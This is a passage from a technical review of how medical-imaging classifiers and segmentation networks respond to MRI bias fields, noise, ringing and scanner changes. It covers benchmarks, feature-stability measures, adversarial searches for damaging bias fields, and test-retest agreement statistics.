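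The two tasks were scored with different metrics, which may explain part of the contrast between their results. If a bias field added eight years to every estimated age, the mean error would rise by up to eight years, but if it shifted all of a classifier's disease scores equally, the AUC would not change. The steady AUC for Alzheimer's staging is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it appears.

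Segmentation, or outlining a tumour, is much less sensitive to bias fields. It is usually scored with the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between two outlines and equals 1 when they are identical. BrainDINO's Dice scores for gliomas were almost unchanged at the strongest bias field but fell sharply under ringing. Shet and colleagues measured a decline from 0.900 to 0.882 under a bias field with a peak swing of 0.8. The bias field and blur were the two most harmful artefacts in their test, while noise and gamma changes had very little effect.

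A smooth bias field barely changes the ratio of intensities between neighbouring voxels, so it preserves most of the information needed to outline a structure. But diagnosing Alzheimer's disease or estimating age can depend on slight intensity differences between distant regions, which a bias field alters. So good segmentation results are poor evidence that a diagnostic classifier will be robust.

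Ghosting is more harmful to outlines because it adds false edges. Mielcarz and colleagues ran an independent segmentation program, TumorSynth, on clean and altered copies of the same scans and compared the two sets of outlines. Average Dice overlap fell from 0.79 at the mildest ghosting to 0.69 at the strongest, and some outlines extended to implausible places outside the head's main anatomy. Rician noise had the second-largest effect. Agreement stayed comparatively high under bias fields and ringing, whereas Wu and colleagues found steep losses from ringing. The two studies used different networks and different strengths of ringing, and either could explain the disagreement. TumorSynth's scores measure only consistency, so an outline that is wrong in the same way in both copies would score 1.

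MedFM-Robust, the benchmark by Cui and colleagues, gives similar results for MRI. It scores outlines by intersection over union, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. Averaged across two segmentation models and several ways of adapting them, artefacts lowered this score by 0.019 on brain tumour MRI, the smallest loss among the five datasets, and by 0.050 on endoscopy images. For brain MRI, MRI-specific artefacts such as bias fields and ghosting lowered the score by 0.004 to 0.020, depending on the model. General changes such as blur, noise and rotation lowered it by 0.013 to 0.045.

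Cui and colleagues suggest that losses on brain MRI were small because controlled acquisition makes the task easier. The small losses may also reflect their severity scale, which sets every artefact to the same range of image similarity. They are an exception in the benchmark, where nine of the fifteen most harmful artefacts were specific to one kind of imaging.

MedFM-Robust's closest task to classification asks general and medical language models that accept images to answer questions about many kinds of medical image. Gemini-2.5-flash, a 2025 model from Google, had the highest accuracy on clean images, at 67.0%, but lost 36.1 percentage points when artefacts were added. MedGemma, a medical model also from Google, lost only 3.1. Motion blur and Gaussian blur were the most harmful artefacts, each lowering accuracy by around 8 points. These averages combine MRI with other types of image,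 so they do not show whether the models can read a brain scan with a bias field.

### How the features change

A classifier's score can stay steady while the features behind it change. Mielcarz and colleagues studied the features directly, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is near 1 if the patients keep their positions relative to one another after the artefact. They compared five encoders:

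| Encoder | Pretraining data | Main pattern under artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| 3DINO | 100,000 MRI, CT and PET volumes of many organs | Most stable overall; gradual loss under spikes and strong bias fields |
| NeuroVFM | 5.24 million brain MRI and CT volumes | Stable under ghosting and ringing, sensitive to spikes |
| Neuro-SimCLR | 44,958 brain MRI scans | Stable under ghosting and ringing, sensitive to noise, bias fields and spikes |
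| BrainFM | About 7,800 real brain images, plus synthetic ones | Stable at mild settings, then increasing losses |
| BrainIAC | 32,015 brain MRI scans | Low CKA for most artefacts, near zero for those made in k-space |

Among the artefacts that act directly on the image (bias fields, noise, blur and gamma changes), bias fields caused the most consistent decline across the encoders as severity rose, even though the gain over the brain changed only moderately. The patterns were broadly similar across all four types of MRI scan, although BrainFM and Neuro-SimCLR varied more between scan types.

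More pretraining data did not guarantee stability. NeuroVFM was pretrained on over fifty times as many volumes as 3DINO but was more sensitive to spikes. The encoders also differ in architecture, training method and image preparation, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. BrainFM's features also changed under bias fields, although its pretraining included estimating a scan's bias field. An encoder can only estimate the field if its features contain information about it, so training an encoder to detect an artefact could make its features more sensitive to that artefact. A robust diagnosis needs features that the artefact does not affect.

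Mielcarz and colleagues also used a statistic called RankMe to measure how many independent directions the features occupy. RankMe often changed little while CKA fell. In those cases, the patients' features were still spread out, but in a different arrangement. A classifier trained on the old arrangement could fail even though the new features still separate the patients well enough to train another one.

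CKA is easier to compare between severities than between encoders. With only 95 patients, even unrelated sets of features can look similar. For two sets of random features, each spread evenly over r directions, a rough calculation gives an expected CKA of r/(r + 95), or about 0.10 for 10 directions and 0.34 for 50. 3DINO had the highest RankMe values, so part of its lead may come from a higher CKA expected by chance. This is less of a problem for the steady decline within each encoder as bias fields grow stronger.

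BrainIAC's CKA approached zero under Gibbs ringing, which suggests that almost nothing remained of the original arrangement of patients. But in the Alzheimer's test with the split by person, its AUC was 0.59 both on clean scans and with the strongest ringing. This is puzzling, because the AUC should have fallen to 0.5 if the features had become unrelated to the originals.

One reason for the discrepancy is that BrainIAC's AUC of 0.59 was only 0.09 above chance, so it had little room to fall. In a test set of about a hundred people, random variation could hide a loss of that size. The tasks and data differed too, with one study using patients with brain tumours and the other using older people with and without dementia. The studies also set ringing on different scales, and the ringing in the Alzheimer's test may have been much milder.

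Alternatively, the classifier may have used features that contribute little to CKA, which weights each direction of variation by the square of its variance. Suppose the features vary in two independent directions, one with 95% of the variance and the other with 5%. If ringing replaces the values in the first direction with unrelated ones of equal variance, CKA falls to about 0.003 in a large sample, but a classifier that uses only the second direction gives exactly the same answers. The directions in which patients vary most are not necessarily those that separate diseased from healthy people.

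Differences in image preparation may be a simpler explanation. In the feature study, the faint background signal created by ringing, ghosting and spikes could have disrupted BrainIAC's normalisation and so changed the brightness of the whole brain. Wu and colleagues added ringing to the raw scan before preparing it. If they then removed the skull, as they did for BrainDINO's pretraining scans, the background would have returned to zero before normalisation. The background signal would explain why BrainIAC was so sensitive to the artefacts made in k-space, but not why its CKA was also low under several others. Measuring CKA and AUC on the same altered scans, prepared the same way, would help to separate the explanations.

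### Sudden failures and misplaced thresholds

An older experiment found that accuracy collapsed abruptly as severity increased, whereas average scores can suggest a gentle decline. In *Learning Brain Tumor Representation in 3D High-Resolution MR Images*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained a state-space model, a type of network that processes the patches of an image as a long sequence. The model classified glioma patients by whether they had a mutation in the IDH gene, which affects prognosis and treatment. The dataset had 467 labelled patients, and the effect of bias fields was tested on one fifth of them.

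Accuracy was 0.990 on the clean scans and at bias coefficients of 0.1 and 0.4. At 0.5 it fell to 0.625, the share of patients whose correct label was 0, because the classifier assigned that label to every patient. Rotating the scans by 90 degrees reduced accuracy only to 0.968, although rotation changes their appearance far more than the bias field does.

The jump between 0.4 and 0.5 is hard to explain by strength alone. If the coefficient works as it does in the TorchIO library, where it limits a set of random numbers, a typical field at 0.5 is only a quarter stronger on a logarithmic scale than one at 0.4. A particular random field may have had an unlucky shape. Alternatively, Hu and colleagues may have amplified the effect when they rescaled each scan to a range of 0 to 255. If they did this after adding the field, one very bright corner could have set the top of the scale and darkened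 the rest of the brain. One accuracy figure per strength is not enough to distinguish these causes.

Another possible explanation for the collapse to a single label is that every score shifted to one side of the threshold while the patients' ranking stayed the same. An AUC for the altered scans would have shown whether the ranking was preserved.

A CT experiment shows that good ranking and a useless threshold can occur together. Ghosal, Ghosal and Lou (2026), in *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of Ischemic Core/Penumbra—Bearing NCCT Slice Classification*, tested whether a network could pick out the slices of a head scan that contain tissue damaged or threatened by a stroke. The test set had 809 slices from 10 patients, and 242 of the slices contained such tissue. They simulated photon noise by replacing each normalised brightness I with

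I′ = Poisson(λI) / λ

Here Poisson(λI) is a random whole number with mean λI. The variance of I′ is I/λ, so smaller values of λ give more noise. The tests used λ = 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40. The formula adds noise to the finished image and does not reproduce the streaks and correlated noise of a real low-dose scan.

Ghosal and colleagues first tested an archived network whose training history had been lost. Its AUC was between 0.92 and 0.94 at the four milder noise settings and 0.83 at λ = 1. But at the usual threshold of 0.5, it found at most 31 of the 242 positive slices at any setting, and none at two settings. They then used separate validation patients to choose a threshold for each noise level, aiming to find at least 90% of the positive slices. These thresholds were tiny and differed by a factor of about 20 between the noisiest and least noisy settings. With them, the classifier found nearly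 all the positive slices in the test set, but it also marked 63% to 95% of the negative slices as positive.

On a second dataset of 52 stroke patients, the archived classifier's AUC rose from 0.47 on the original slices to 0.75 with added noise at λ = 5. Noise cannot add information about a stroke, so the noisy images were probably more like the classifier's training images than the originals were. Robustness therefore depends on the training data.

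### Whether uncertainty gives a warning

A fall in accuracy would be less dangerous if the network also became less certain, because a hospital could then send doubtful scans to a radiologist. Shet and colleagues tested two measures of uncertainty as possible warning signs in tumour segmentation. The first was a single network's confidence at each voxel, defined as the larger of P and 1 − P, where P is the predicted probability of tumour. The second was the variance in predicted probability across three networks trained from different random starting points.

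Under the severe bias field, the single network made more mistakes, but its average uncertainty rose by only about 5%. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose by about 25%, from 0.077 to 0.096. Disagreement among the three networks responded several times as strongly, rising by about 23% under the bias field and 31% under severe blur.

These increases are averages over 271 patients and don't show that disagreement would identify an individual bad scan. Disagreement already varies between patients because some tumours are harder to outline than others, and an increase of 23% might be small compared with that variation. A practical test would need to report how many degraded scans an alarm based on disagreement catches and how many good scans it flags by mistake. Within a scan, uncertainty also became slightly worse at locating the network's errors,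 with the AUC falling from about 0.87 to 0.86.

The task may be harder for a diagnostic classifier. A segmentation network makes predictions for many thousands of voxels, so random variation in disagreement partly averages out, but a classifier produces only one score per scan. That score can provide little warning, as the CT study shows. When Ghosal and colleagues put a noise-removal network in front of their archived classifier, half of the slices with stroke damage received scores below about 0.00002 at λ = 10, 20 and 40. Read as probabilities, those scores would mean near certainty that there was no damage.

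### Correction and augmentation

Hospitals can try to protect a classifier by correcting the image first or by including artefacts in the training data, known as augmentation. None of the experiments described here compared classifiers trained with and without N4 correction, or with and without simulated bias fields. The evidence on correction and augmentation comes from other artefacts, or from networks that happened to lack one kind of augmentation.

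The CT study is the most direct test of correction. Ghosal and colleagues measured the archived classifier's average precision on noisy slices before and after a U-Net, a common type of image-to-image network, removed the noise. Average precision summarises the share of flagged slices that are truly positive as the threshold for flagging falls. Random ranking would score about 0.30 here.

| λ (smaller means more noise) | Noisy slices | After noise removal |
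|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 40 | 0.88 | 0.51 |

Noise removal improved the classifier's performance only at the noisiest setting and severely reduced it at the mildest ones. Yet the cleaned images' structural similarity to the originals rose from 0.76 to 0.99 as λ increased. A correction can therefore make an image look better and still make the classifier perform worse. The correction may have removed signs of the stroke, or the cleaned images may have been unlike the classifier's training images. In the second case, training the classifier on corrected images should help.

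The same concern applies to N4. A classifier trained on N4-corrected scans may do worse on uncorrected ones, and vice versa, even when the remaining bias field is mild. This is a reason to use the same correction in training and in the clinic. It does not show whether N4 makes a classifier more robust, because N4 is a different kind of correction from a noise-removal network and changes an image much more smoothly.

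Ghosal and colleagues also trained new classifiers on slices with noise at all five settings. Average precision then stayed between 0.858 and 0.863 across these settings. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifiers found about two thirds of the positive slices, with a false-alarm rate of 5% to 7%. Adding a noise-removal network and training it together with the classifier did not improve average precision (difference −0.021, 95% interval −0.063 to 0.019).

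No matching classifier was trained without noise, so the apparent strong protection cannot be confidently credited to augmentation. The flat scores are also suspicious. Brain tissue measures about 35 Hounsfield units and dense skull often more than 1,500, so dividing each slice by its maximum gives brain tissue a normalised brightness of only about 0.02. At λ = 1, about 98% of brain pixels would therefore be black and most of the rest white, which would hide all but the largest areas of early stroke damage, yet average precision was still 0.861. The classifiers may have relied on coarse cues such as the shape of the skull, which indicates the height of the slice in the head, since some heights are more likely than others to contain a stroke. If they used such cues instead of the disease itself, their robustness to noise is of limited value.

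Some evidence suggests that augmentation protects mainly against the artefacts it includes. Hu and colleagues varied position, noise and gamma in their training scans but do not list bias fields, and their classifier failed under a strong bias field. Shet and colleagues used nnU-Net, a segmentation system that by default adds noise, blur and changes in contrast and gamma during training, but no bias fields. Noise and gamma changes had little effect on its outlines, while bias fields did more harm. Blur was also harmful even though the training included it, so including an artefact in augmentation does not guarantee protection against it.

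How a pretrained network is adapted can also affect its robustness. Cui and colleagues found that artefacts lowered a segmentation model's score by an average of 0.025 when all its weights had been updated, and by 0.048 with LoRA, which trains only small additions to the network. The difference was less consistent on brain MRI. MRI-specific artefacts lowered one model's score by 0.011 after full training and 0.020 after LoRA, and the other's by 0.017 and 0.016. LoRA's main disadvantage on brain MRI was on clean scans, where the two models' outlines scored 0.76 and 0.73, compared with 0.88 and 0.86 after full training.

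## Searching for the most damaging bias field

A classifier can do well under most bias fields and fail under a few. Suppose that 1% of the fields in some range make it misdiagnose a particular patient. Shet and colleagues applied one random field per severity to all their patients, and a single random field would miss this failure 99% of the time. Twenty random fields would miss it 82% of the time, and an experimenter would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A search instead calculates how the network's output responds to small changes in the field, then changes the field in the direction that does the most harm.

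Random sampling can miss failures that a search finds. In *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues (2026) trained a network that distinguished two types of brain tumour on MRI with 96% accuracy. They then changed the brightness of every voxel by up to 0.05 standard deviations. No predictions flipped when they chose the direction of each change at random, but 74% flipped when they chose it using the network's gradient, which shows whether brightening a voxel raises or lowers the error.

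The gap is so large partly because each patient's input has 8.4 million numbers. If a network responds roughly linearly and its weights are random, the worst pattern of n small changes moves the score about 0.8√n times as far as a typical random pattern. This factor is about 2,300 for 8.4 million numbers but only 3.6 for a bias field with 20 coefficients. Random bias fields therefore come much closer to the worst possible bias field than random noise does to the worst possible noise.

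### The optimisation problem

For an image x with correct label y, the search tries to solve

maximise over a: L( s(f_a · x), y )

subject to |f_a(r) − 1| ≤ α at every position r,

where f_a(r) = exp( Σⱼ aⱼ bⱼ(r) )

The coefficients a = (a₁, a₂, …) set the amounts of a few fixed smooth patterns bⱼ, such as low powers of the coordinates, as in TorchIO's simulator. The network s turns the altered image into a probability for each label, and the loss L is large when the correct label gets a low probability. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label, so the loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 1.61 when p is 0.2.

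Without the limit α, the search could black out the image. A "20%" field, with gains from 0.9 to 1.1, corresponds to α = 0.1. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025) gives 10–20% as the common range in MRI, so an α much above 0.1 allows stronger fields than ordinary scans have.

The gradient of the loss with respect to one coefficient is

∂L/∂aⱼ = Σᵣ g(r) · x′(r) · bⱼ(r)

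where x′ is the altered image and g(r) is the change in loss per unit of brightness at position r. Pixel noise can exploit every g(r) separately. In a smooth field, neighbouring pixels must change together, so positive and negative values of g largely cancel, and only sensitivities that persist over a broad area add up.

The program starts from a random field, moves the coefficients a small step along the gradient, scales the field back if it exceeds the limit, and repeats. It may stop at a field that is more damaging than its neighbours but not the most damaging overall, so careful experimenters run it from several starting points and keep the most damaging field.

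### The chest X-ray study

Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020) ran an early search for the most damaging bias field, reported in *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-Based X-Ray Recognition*. They used a dataset of 5,863 chest X-rays labelled "pneumonia" or "normal" and three standard image networks, ResNet50, DenseNet121 and MobileNet.

They first let the logarithm of the field vary freely from pixel to pixel. This fooled ResNet50, but the "field" looked like noise. They then made the log field a polynomial of degree up to 10 and allowed the search to warp its coordinates, as if stretching a rubber sheet pinned at 16 × 16 control points. The search maximised

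L − λ₁ · Σ|aⱼ| − λ₂ · Σ|θᵢ − θᵢ⁰|

where θ describes the warp and θ⁰ is no warp at all. The two penalties, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, favour small coefficients and little warping. Each search took ten steps, and each step changed every coefficient by 0.06.

For comparison, Tian and colleagues ran five pixel-noise attacks that changed pixel brightness by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tested transfer, meaning whether an image altered to fool one network fools another. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

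| Network under test | Accuracy on originals | Bias field | Best pixel noise | Bias field made for another network | Best pixel noise made for another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 88.6% | 38.7% | 100% | 7.8–20.1% | 2.5% |
| DenseNet121 | 87.8% | 34.5% | 100% | 14.1–19.0% | 0.2% |
| MobileNet | 88.9% | 33.5% | 100% | 6.0–7.6% | 1.3% |

The percentages appear to be success rates calculated over correctly classified images only. If so, ResNet50 classified at most 0.886 × (1 − 0.387), or 54%, of all test images correctly under the worst field. The same calculation gives 58% for DenseNet121 and 59% for MobileNet.

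The lower success rate of bias fields is expected given the cancellation in the gradient. However, on DenseNet121 and MobileNet, the bias field succeeded slightly more often than a single-step gradient noise attack, which succeeded on about 30% of images.

Transfer is important because a scanner's field doesn't depend on which network will classify the image. Tian and colleagues think their fields transfer better because they are more realistic and reveal weaknesses that networks share. *SmoothFool* (Dabouei, 2020) also found that smoother changes transfer better between networks trained on ordinary photographs. But the size of the changes may explain part of the difference. At least one of the noise attacks searches for the smallest change that fools its target network, so the result is unlikely to fool another network, whereas the field search doesn't minimise the change. The transfer rates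 are also uncertain by several percentage points. With apparently identical settings, fields made for ResNet50 fooled MobileNet 7.6% of the time in one comparison and 11.4% in another.

The broadest gradients seem to have caused much of the damage. When Tian and colleagues removed the three lowest powers from the polynomial, the fields became less smooth, but the attack's success rate on ResNet50 fell from 38% to 19%. Having fewer coefficients may explain some of this drop. Changing the number of control points for the warp made almost no difference.

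The study's main weakness is that it neither sets a hard limit on the gain nor reports the gains that the search reached. Ten steps of 0.06 allow each coefficient to move by 0.6, but dozens of terms can add up near a corner, so this hardly restricts the field. Tian and colleagues describe most of the changes as imperceptible and support this with BRISQUE, an automatic score of image quality. But they call the noise in the noise attacks obvious, and most of those attacks scored about the same as the bias fields, so BRISQUE is little help in judging realism. Without the gains, the range of fields for which 54% is a ceiling cannot be stated in physical terms.

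### What a smooth field stands for in an X-ray

An X-ray machine has no receive coils, so the MRI explanation of a bias field does not apply. Tian and colleagues attribute the field to spatial variations in radiation, but support this with a review of MRI correction. A smooth field is still plausible because the beam is weaker towards one side of the tube, the tube may be tilted or off-centre, and a slightly rotated patient presents more tissue on one side. Detector calibration removes the fixed part of this unevenness but not the part that changes with each patient's position.

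Multiplication is a rough model for these effects. The intensity that reaches the detector at position r is I₀(r) · exp(−A(r)), where I₀ is the beam's intensity without a patient and A is the body's total attenuation along the ray, so an uneven beam multiplies the raw signal. But X-ray software usually takes the logarithm of that signal, which gives log I₀(r) − A(r), and then adjusts the contrast. In the finished image, the unevenness is closer to an added gradient than to a multiplying factor. The networks did fail on the altered images, but the study had no measured fields from X-ray machines, so it cannot show how often a hospital would see such images.

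### Searches on MRI classifiers

Later searches on MRI classifiers, including those in Pagonis and colleagues (November 2026) and *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack* (2026), have mostly used pixel noise. The closest work on bias fields is *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations* (2023), in which Henriksen and Lomuscio studied a network that sorts MRI slices into four tumour classes. They set up the same maximisation over field coefficients, but calculated a guaranteed upper bound on the loss instead of searching for a damaging field. This gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy but does not produce examples of misclassified images. There still seems to be no published search that reports which MRI scans a classifier gets wrong under the worst bias field within a stated range of gains.

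Pixel-noise results cannot fill this gap. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, every field with gains between 0.9 and 1.1 changes each pixel by at most 0.1, so a network that withstood all noise of that size would also withstand all those fields. Ordinary networks don't withstand such noise, but their failure doesn't show whether any smooth field would fool them. Tests with much weaker noise don't cover these fields either. In a brain image with a mean brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15, a gain of 1.1 changes a voxel of average brightness by 0.33 standard deviations, more than six times the largest change that Pagonis and colleagues allowed.

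The limits set on each type of perturbation can change which one appears more damaging. In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam tested a small chest X-ray network by making the whole image uniformly brighter or darker by up to 10 grey levels out of 255, or by adding pixel noise of up to 5. Their programs found 23 failures under brightness shifts and one under noise, and they conclude that brightness shifts expose more severe failures. With equal limits, however, every brightness shift is also a permitted noise pattern, so noise would have to cause failures in at least as many images.

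For MRI, the search should also include the hospital's image preparation, because N4 bias correction might remove the field that the search finds. The experimenter can apply each candidate field to the raw scan and run N4 before classification. However, gradients are hard to compute through N4, so the search has to use trial and error, which takes many more runs.

### Training on the fields a search finds

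The same search can supply training images. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation*, used it to train a network that outlines the heart muscle. Their training adds a term of the form

minimise over w, maximise over c: D( s_w(x), s_w(f_c · x) )

where w are the network's weights, c holds the values of a smooth B-spline field at 4 × 4 control points, and D measures the disagreement between the outlines on the original and altered images. The inner step finds a field that changes the network's answer, and the outer step adjusts the weights so that the answer changes less. Because D compares two predictions, the method also works on scans that nobody has labelled. Chen and colleagues limited the gain to between 0.7 and 1.3 and took only one search step per image to save time.

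One experiment used 14 healthy people for training and 84 others, 80 of whom had heart disease, for testing. Average Dice overlap with the correct outlines was 0.841 with ordinary augmentation, such as rotation and changes of overall brightness. It was 0.852 when random bias fields were added, 0.853 with searched pixel noise and 0.868 with searched bias fields. Searched fields helped more when labels were very scarce. With a single labelled person, they raised the score from 0.560 to 0.650.

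These results are weak evidence of robustness to scanner effects. Chen and colleagues had corrected all the images with N4, so the test scans contained little bias field. The improvement came almost entirely on diseased hearts, while the score on healthy ones rose only from 0.911 to 0.912. Training on the bias fields found by the search apparently made the network rely more on shape and less on brightness, which helped it with unfamiliar anatomy.

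Follow-up work has continued to focus on segmentation. The same group's *Enhancing MR Image Segmentation with Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2021) searches over random chains of noise, bias field, movement and deformation, and *Domain Generalization with Adversarial Intensity Attack for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) searches for damaging changes to the brightness scale. For classifiers, Henriksen and Lomuscio warn that adversarial training doesn't cover every harmful input and that networks often resist the attack used in training better than other attacks. A network trained against a one-step search may still fail under a bias field that takes fifty steps to find.

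### Whether the worst field matters in practice

Each failure that a search finds is a real error by the network on that altered image, so accuracy under the search is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a better search can only lower that bound. If a search finds no failures, some may still exist, because it may have taken too few steps or started in the wrong place.

A search can be nearly exhaustive when there are very few coefficients. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) locates the worst geometric change to a photograph with high precision in a few seconds. Trying every combination of ten values per coefficient takes 1,000 runs for a bias field with three coefficients, but 10²⁰ for one with twenty.

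A search for the most damaging bias field does not measure how often such fields occur in practice. Fields in real scans are not chosen to cause errors, and deliberate tampering is unlikely because, as *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* points out, clinical MRI systems are usually closed and protected by passwords. The usual argument for searching anyway is that many scanners and patients will eventually produce the rare cases, but this depends on how rare they are. If one scan in 10,000 has a field that changes the classifier's answer, a million scans contain about 100 such errors, but if the figure is one in a trillion, they almost certainly contain none.

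The objection is convincing for pixel noise, since random noise of the same size flipped none of Pagonis and colleagues' predictions. It is weaker for bias fields. In the linear estimate with 20 coefficients, a field that moves the score half as far as the worst one is 1.8 standard deviations from the average, and roughly one random field in 28 moves the score at least that far in the harmful direction. *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations* (2022) searched for the rotation that most damaged images reconstructed by neural networks. Quality dropped substantially over a range of angles around the worst one, so a random rotation could also cause a failure.

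Scans from the same hospital have similar bias fields because the hospital uses the same coils and positions its patients in much the same way, so real fields are not independent draws. If a hospital's typical field causes classification errors, they will affect many of its patients but barely change the average error rate across all hospitals.

An experimenter can estimate how vulnerable a classifier is by drawing random fields close to the one the search found and counting how many also cause the error. If nearly all of them do, a scanner's field only has to be close to the one found to cause the error, but if almost none do, the failure probably has little practical importance. Either result is relevant to patients only if the search stayed within the range of field shapes and gains measured on real scanners.

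## Repeated scans of the same person or object

In repeated scans, real machines produce the artefacts, whereas a search can find a bias field that no scanner would produce. An experimenter images the same person or object at least twice and changes only the scanner, the protocol or the amount of movement. As in a simulated test, any change in the classifier's output then comes from the acquisition.

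Two scans on the same machine also differ slightly, because noise is random and a person's position changes between scans. Careful experimenters therefore also repeat the scan on the same machine. If 3% of predictions change between two scans on one machine and 10% change between machines, only the 7-percentage-point difference is evidence that the choice of machine affects predictions.

### Measuring agreement

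Suppose that a classifier gives five people the following scores on two scanners, and labels anyone above 0.50 as diseased.

| Person | Scanner A | Scanner B | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.08 |

The mean shift is 0.10. The prediction for person 3 changes from healthy to diseased, so the share of changed predictions is 20%. The five people rank in the same order on both scanners, so the AUC is the same whatever their true diagnoses.

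Another measure compares the variation within each person with the variation between people. It splits the variance of the scores into a part from real differences between people (σ²ₚ), a part from the average shift between scanners (σ²ₛ) and a remainder (σ²ₑ). The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share that comes from people:

ICC for agreement = σ²ₚ / (σ²ₚ + σ²ₛ + σ²ₑ)

ICC for consistency = σ²ₚ / (σ²ₚ + σ²ₑ)

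The consistency version ignores any shift that is the same for everyone. In the example, the three variances are 0.0698, 0.0050 and 0.0002, so the ICC is 0.93 for agreement and 0.997 for consistency. Researchers usually call values above 0.9 excellent, yet one of the five people got a different diagnosis. The ICC also depends on who takes part. If the five people's scores were half as spread out, the same scanner errors would give an agreement ICC of only 0.77.

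The smallest detectable change doesn't have this weakness, because it is in the units of the score itself:

SDC = 1.96 · √2 · √(σ²ₛ + σ²ₑ)

Here, measurement error could easily explain a rise of less than 0.20 in a person's score between scans on different machines.

### Volunteers who visit several MRI scanners

Published tests on travelling volunteers have mostly used brain-age models, not diagnostic classifiers. They usually measure the gap between a person's estimated and actual age. *Predicting brain age with deep learning from raw imaging data* (2016) tested a neural network on raw scans and found an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.94 for two scans on one machine, but 0.66 between a Siemens and a Philips machine. A simpler model that used maps of grey matter was as reliable between machines as within one. This suggests that raw brightness was the part of the input most affected by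 the change of scanner, but only 11 people were scanned on both machines. *Local Brain-Age*, which estimates an age for every voxel, reported a similar fall in ICC, from 0.98 to 0.76. The group sizes and scanner makes were the same in both studies, so the second probably used the same people and adds little independent evidence.

In *Repeatability and reproducibility of brain age estimates in multiple sclerosis*, Bos, van Nederpelt and colleagues (2025) scanned each of 30 people with multiple sclerosis and 10 healthy people twice on each of three machines within four hours. Between the two scans on a machine, participants got up, walked a few steps and lay down again. The researchers ran three public brain-age models on the scans.

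| Model | SDC, same scanner | SDC, different scanners | Average gap between patients and healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| brainageR | 2.1 years | 6.6 years | 4.1–4.3 years |
| DeepBrainNet | 2.4 years | 22.7 years | 4.5–5.2 years |
| MIDI | 3.2 years | 5.6 years | 1.6–2.3 years |

All three models were precise on a single scanner, but across scanners the smallest detectable change in one person was larger than the average effect of the disease. A doctor who followed a patient on two different scanners could therefore mistake a difference between the scanners for a change in the brain. Studies of large groups are less affected because random errors partly average out.

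The models' published accuracy was a poor guide to their stability. DeepBrainNet was trained on data from 11,729 people, far more than the other two, and its reported error of 3.7 years was lower than brainageR's 4.9. But its estimates were consistently lower on the General Electric (GE) scanner than on the two Siemens scanners, and the ICC for consistency between the GE scanner and the 3 T Siemens scanner was only 0.61. Uniform shifts do not affect this version of the ICC, so the error must also have varied from person to person, and subtracting a constant would not remove it. An earlier test with 60 people, described in *Ten Years of BrainAGE as a Neuroimaging Biomarker of Brain Aging*, found a shift between 1.5 T and 3 T scans. The recommended correction was to centre each set of scores on zero.

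Field strength doesn't explain DeepBrainNet's failure, because its estimates agreed well between the 1.5 T and 3 T Siemens scanners (0.97) but not between the two 3 T scanners from different manufacturers. But the GE scanner also had a different head coil and pulse sequence, so the experiment can't separate the effects of uneven brightness and altered contrast. Of the three models, only brainageR corrects the bias field before making its estimate. The MIDI model doesn't, yet it had the smallest error between scanners, so not every network needs this correction to give consistent estimates across scanners.

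Larger collections could support more such tests. *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation* provides scans of 20 healthy people, each scanned on six 3 T scanners. Nine of them also had five extra scans on a single machine. Short intervals between visits are important because, over long periods, the effects of ageing mix with those of changing scanners. This is a problem for *Patch‐wise brain age longitudinal reliability*, which used scans of one healthy volunteer from various machines over 17 years.

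### Fruit in the scanner

A phantom is an object scanned in place of a patient. It doesn't move or age, and its correct label is certain. *Robustness of radiomics-based machine learning to real-world MRI distribution shifts* (2026), from the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ), used 16 fruits of four kinds as phantoms and scanned them with five MRI sequences. The researchers outlined each fruit in several ways and calculated 107 features, which are numerical summaries of properties such as brightness and texture. They then trained classifiers made of many small decision trees to identify the kind of fruit.

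One set of classifiers used all 107 features, another used features stable within a single sequence, and a third used eight features stable across sequences. All three did about equally well when training and test scans came from the same sequence. When the sequence changed, the classifiers with the eight stable features kept much more of their accuracy, a difference that would not have shown up in an ordinary test on one sequence. Training on several sequences also helped, though some loss remained.

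Calibration suffered more than accuracy, and the calibration error reached 0.4 when both the sequence and the outlines changed. A classifier that is 90% confident on average but right only half the time has an error of this size. Artificially varying the features during training improved calibration more consistently than rescaling the confidence afterwards, but its effect on accuracy was mixed.

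Changing the sequence was a harsher test than most changes of hospital would be. The five sequences included both T1-weighted scans, where water is dark, and T2-weighted scans, where it is bright, and a clinical classifier would normally receive only the type of scan it was trained on. Fruits are also smaller than heads, so radio waves probably interfere less inside them, and the bias field should be weaker. Because they scanned only 16 objects, the DKFZ team treat their findings as hypotheses to test on patients.

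### Movement on request

The MR-ART collection contains three brain scans from each of 148 healthy adults. The volunteers lay still for one scan, nodded five times during another and ten times during the third. Neuroradiologists who did not know which scan was which graded the images as good, medium or too poor for diagnosis.

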